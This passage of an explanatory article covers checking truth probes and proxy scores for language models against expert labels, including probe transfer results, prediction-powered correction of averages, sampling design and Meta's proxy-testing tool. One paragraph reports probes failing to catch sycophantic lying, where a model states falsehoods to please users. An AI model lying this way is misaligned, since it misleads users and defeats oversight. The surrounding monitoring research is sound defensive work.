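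Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but some on later layers tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on easy questions. Choosing a layer this way requires no labels on hard questions.

### Why natural errors may be harder to catch

Mallen and colleagues knew that their models had the right answers, because the same fine-tuning had taught them to give those answers to Alice. A model that makes a natural mistake may never have had the right answer. If it didn't, the verdict is absent, in the terms of the logic experiments, and no probe can recover it.

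A probe trained on easy labels could also learn to detect what a layperson finds convincing instead of what is true, because the two usually coincide on questions that a layperson can check. They differ on hard cases, such as a fluent diagnosis that only a specialist would reject. Bob's mistakes don't test which property a probe has learned, because nobody would find it convincing that 312 and 45 make 457.

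The easy and hard questions were also very similar in form. The hard sums just had bigger numbers, whereas a specialist's question usually differs from a layperson's in vocabulary, length and the number of steps needed to answer it. Medical probes lost much of their accuracy even when only the exam changed.

### Tests on harder questions

More recent experiments in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied the difficulty without planting errors, using statements about cities and sums of one to three steps. The table gives AUROCs for linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

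| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sums | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
| "Exactly 2 of these cities are in France", with two cities listed | The same kind of statement with five cities listed | 0.57 |
| Statements with five cities listed | Statements with five cities listed | 0.82 |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | below 0.65 |

The 0.96 is impressive, since arithmetic and geography have little in common. But the probe trained on two-city lists was barely better than guessing on five-city lists. The 0.82 shows that the hidden states still carried the information. With two cities, the model can check each fact separately without counting, which may be why the easy labels led to the wrong direction. Three-city lists already caused trouble. Harder statements were also longer, so the number of steps may not explain the whole drop.

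The same experiments show a danger in choosing the layer by how well a probe does on easy questions. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was about zero between layers 4 and 10, meaning that it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. It worked on negations only from the middle layers onward. Mallen and colleagues' rule would have picked a layer near the start of the 4-to-10 range.

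Probes trained on easy labels have also worked on tasks that look much harder. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. It scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, where methods that had to learn from mostly safe examples scored at most 0.75. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach scored only 0.67. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on trivia to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes still beat other methods on a harder task that required combining several facts, though their lead shrank to between 4 and 15 points. A classifier that read only the text of the question did slightly better than the probes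 on trivia, but its performance fell much more on new kinds of question, which is good evidence for using the model's internal signals.

Canavan and colleagues also found a kind of failure that Bob's mistakes can't reveal. They gave a model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most of the methods they tested. Extra punctuation or a change of tense lowered it much less. When they asked whether political statements were factually accurate, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

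The scores were a poor guide to whether a question had a right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions. The opinions should have scored near the middle because they are neither true nor false, so the mathematics should have accounted for nearly all of the spread in the scores. Instead, it accounted for less than 60% for every method that worked without labels on the hard task.

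Probes for lying also transfer unevenly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model says something false to please the user. Training on all the kinds together gave good results on every one. So there is a direction that covers them all, but labels for only some of them aren't enough to find it.

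A modest number of expert labels would expose most of these failures. With 100 hard cases, half good and half bad, the uncertainty in a measured AUROC is roughly 0.1 either way, which is small enough to tell 0.57 from 0.82. At ten minutes a label, this would take a specialist about 17 hours.

### Correcting the average score

Experts can also correct a signal without making it any better. Suppose someone wants to know how good a system's outputs are on average. Let *Y* be the expert's label for an output, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and let *S* be the signal's score. For every output,

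*Y* = *S* + (*Y* − *S*),

so the average label equals the average score plus the average error of the score. The average score is easy to calculate for all *N* outputs. Experts only need to label a random sample of *n* to estimate the average error. This gives

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ),

where *j* runs over all the outputs and *i* over the sample.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The scores can come from any machine-learning model, with no assumptions about how it works or how accurate it is.

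Suppose 10,000 outputs have an average score of 0.86. Experts label a random 200 of them and find that 78% are good. Those 200 have an average score of 0.85, which is 0.07 too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 0.86 − 0.07 = 0.79, or 79% good. This is slightly above the experts' 78% because the sample's average score was slightly lower than the full set's.

The uncertainty has two parts, one from each average:

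standard error = √(Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *S*)/*n*).

If the scores have a variance of 0.05 and the errors a variance of 0.10, the standard error is √(0.05/10,000 + 0.10/200), or about 0.022. Almost all of it comes from the 200 labels, so scoring another million outputs would hardly help. If 79% of outputs are good, the labels have a variance of 0.79 × 0.21, or 0.166, and using them alone would give a standard error of 0.029. Without the signal, the experts would have had to label about 330 outputs to get down to 0.022, which is about 130 more.

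### How many labels a signal can save

A bad signal can make the estimate less precise. If the scores in the example were unrelated to quality, the variance of *Y* − *S* would be 0.166 + 0.05, and the standard error would rise to 0.033. The 200 labels would then give only about as much precision as 150 labels used without the scores.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the signal a weight λ:

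estimate = (average label in the sample) + λ × (average score of all outputs − average score in the sample).

With λ = 1, this is the formula above. With λ = 0, it ignores the signal. The standard error is smallest at

λ = Cov(*Y*, *S*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*S*)),

which is zero when the signal and the labels are unrelated. In the worked example, the best weight is about 1.14, and using it instead of 1 makes almost no difference. Since the weight has to come from the same small sample, it is only approximate, but with enough labels the weighted estimate is never less precise than the labels alone.

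With the best weight and very many scored outputs, the variance shrinks to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between score and label. The next table converts this into AUROC, assuming that 79% of outputs are good and that the scores of good and bad outputs follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the signal | What 200 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 218 labels |
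| 0.80 | 247 labels |
| 0.90 | 309 labels |
| 0.95 | 380 labels |

The worked example corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92, which few of the signals for medical answers reached. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would save 18 labels, which may be too few to justify the effort of fitting it.

Verdicts from another language model can also be of limited help. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that a language model's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers matched human users' votes 68% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, according to a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the error variance equals the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average bias. With 32% disagreement and little bias, the error variance is about 0.32. The variance of the votes themselves can't exceed 0.25, so an unweighted correction would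 be less precise than the votes alone. With the best weight, and if each answer in a pair wins about half the time, 200 votes would give about the same precision as 230 votes without the model. To try to improve on this, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trains a classifier to predict where the model and the users will agree.

### Which outputs the experts should label

The correction works only if the sample resembles the full set, so it fails if experts label only the suspicious outputs. In the earlier example, a check flags 230 of 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and clears 770, 10 of them wrong. If a cleared answer scores 1 and a flagged one scores 0, the average score is 0.77. Experts who label only flagged answers will find that 83% of them are right, although all of them scored 0. The correction is then +0.83, and adding it to 0.77 gives an estimated share of right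 answers of 160%.

That result is obviously impossible, but a less extreme selection would give a wrong number that looked believable. These experts would also never see the 10 errors the check missed. A random sample includes unflagged answers in proportion to their share of all answers, and on average it gives a correction of +0.18 and the true figure of 95%.

Experts can still spend more of their time on flagged answers if someone sets the sampling rates in advance and weights the results to match. In a much larger set with the same proportions, they could label 100 flagged and 100 cleared answers, then give the flagged group's error rate a weight of 23% and the cleared group's a weight of 77%. The standard error of the overall error rate would be 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample of 200.

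The labelled sample must also be separate from the labels that trained the probe. A probe usually makes smaller errors on its training cases than on new ones, so a correction based on those cases would be too weak. The usual formulas also assume that the sampling doesn't change in response to the results, so they don't cover a team that keeps labelling until the estimate looks good enough. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for rankings in which earlier votes determine which models to compare next.

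### Averages and single outputs

An estimate of 0.79 means that about 2,100 of the 10,000 outputs are bad, but it doesn't show which ones. Subtracting 0.07 from every score would correct the average without changing the ranking. Even a signal that gave every output the same score would lead to a valid estimate, because the estimate would then depend only on the labels.

The corrected average is useful for decisions about a whole system, such as whether to release it or which of two models to buy. But a hospital that wants to let some answers through without review needs to have experts check a random sample of the answers that score above its threshold, because those are the answers it would stop reviewing. If the experts found no errors in a sample of 200, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

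The correction also treats the experts' labels as true. If the experts share a mistaken belief, the estimate will move towards it, and the standard error will not reflect this bias.

### Proxies that Meta rejected

Companies also use surrogate measures, which they usually call proxies. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to test proxies before relying on them. The software checks whether the labelled sample represents the full population, whether the proxy tracks the real outcome case by case, whether it gives the right average, and whether the relationship holds in new settings. The paper's two detailed cases use cheaper human reviews and predictions from separate models rather than hidden states, but the same checks apply to any signal.

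Four of the six applications ended with a proxy that Meta could use. In the other two, the team rejected every candidate. One rejection stopped Meta from training an advertising model on biased data.

The other concerned scams on a messaging platform. Expert reviewers had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but most of the labels came from a review queue full of accounts that had already looked suspicious. (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality.) Scams made up 31.9% of the labelled sample, but 3.0% after the team reweighted it to resemble the whole platform. The three proxies had done well on the suspicious accounts, but after reweighting they caught only 17% to 32% of scams.

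The team also tried a prediction-powered correction without reweighting. It lowered one proxy's estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted estimate of 3.0%, because it removed the proxy's error on the wrong population. The 3.0% is also uncertain, because a few accounts carried most of the weight and no formula could make up for the lack of a random sample.

One of the accepted proxies shows the opposite pattern. Meta has to wait at least 60 days to measure how an experiment affects unpaid bills, so it used a model to predict the outcome immediately. The model was inaccurate for individual cases, but across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, its estimated effects explained 82% of the variation in the real effects and had the same sign in 23 of the comparisons. Meta now uses the model to decide whether an effect is positive or negative, and waits for the real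 outcome when the size matters.

Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting a proxy can increase the error. The correction helps only if the proxy's bias is larger than the standard error of the bias estimate, which is about 0.022 in the worked example. A bias of 0.07 is well above this. If the true bias were 0.01, the uncorrected average would usually be closer to the truth. But 200 labels are too few to show that the bias is that small, because a measured bias of 0.01 is compatible with a true bias of 0.05. Skipping the correction makes sense only if a team has much more evidence from earlier rounds.

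### When to validate again

A signal that passes these tests may later stop working without any visible fault. Naveed and colleagues point out that a system can stay online and return well-formed responses while the quality of those responses declines. Users may start asking different questions, or a change elsewhere in the software may alter the model's input.

Some changes call for new expert labels before anyone relies on the signal again, most clearly a new version of the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transferred between sycophantic lying and other kinds of falsehood much better in base models than in the chat models made from them, so further training can change what a probe detects. A new prompt can also matter. When Poulis and colleagues added a request to judge whether a statement was correct, probes trained without the request lost accuracy, sometimes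 sharply. A new group of users also needs its own check.

A proxy's success on earlier versions of a model gives some reassurance that it will work on the next, but only after many versions. Darmon and colleagues treat predictions of how a proxy will behave in a new setting as unreliable when they rest on fewer than five earlier settings, and as reasonably stable from about ten. A team that has validated a probe on three versions of a model therefore can't assume that it will work on the fourth.

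Gradual changes have no clear start date, so having experts continuously label a small random sample is more useful than checking on a fixed schedule. Suppose the score's average error in the worked example grows by 0.10. The experts would need about 130 new labels to have an 80% chance of detecting this, because the original error was estimated from only 200 labels and is uncertain. At 20 labels a week, that would take more than six weeks, and a medical advice system would need a faster rate. If the error grew by only 0.05, the experts would miss it about four times in ten even with unlimited new labels. Catching small changes therefore requires more labels at the start, while the signal still works.
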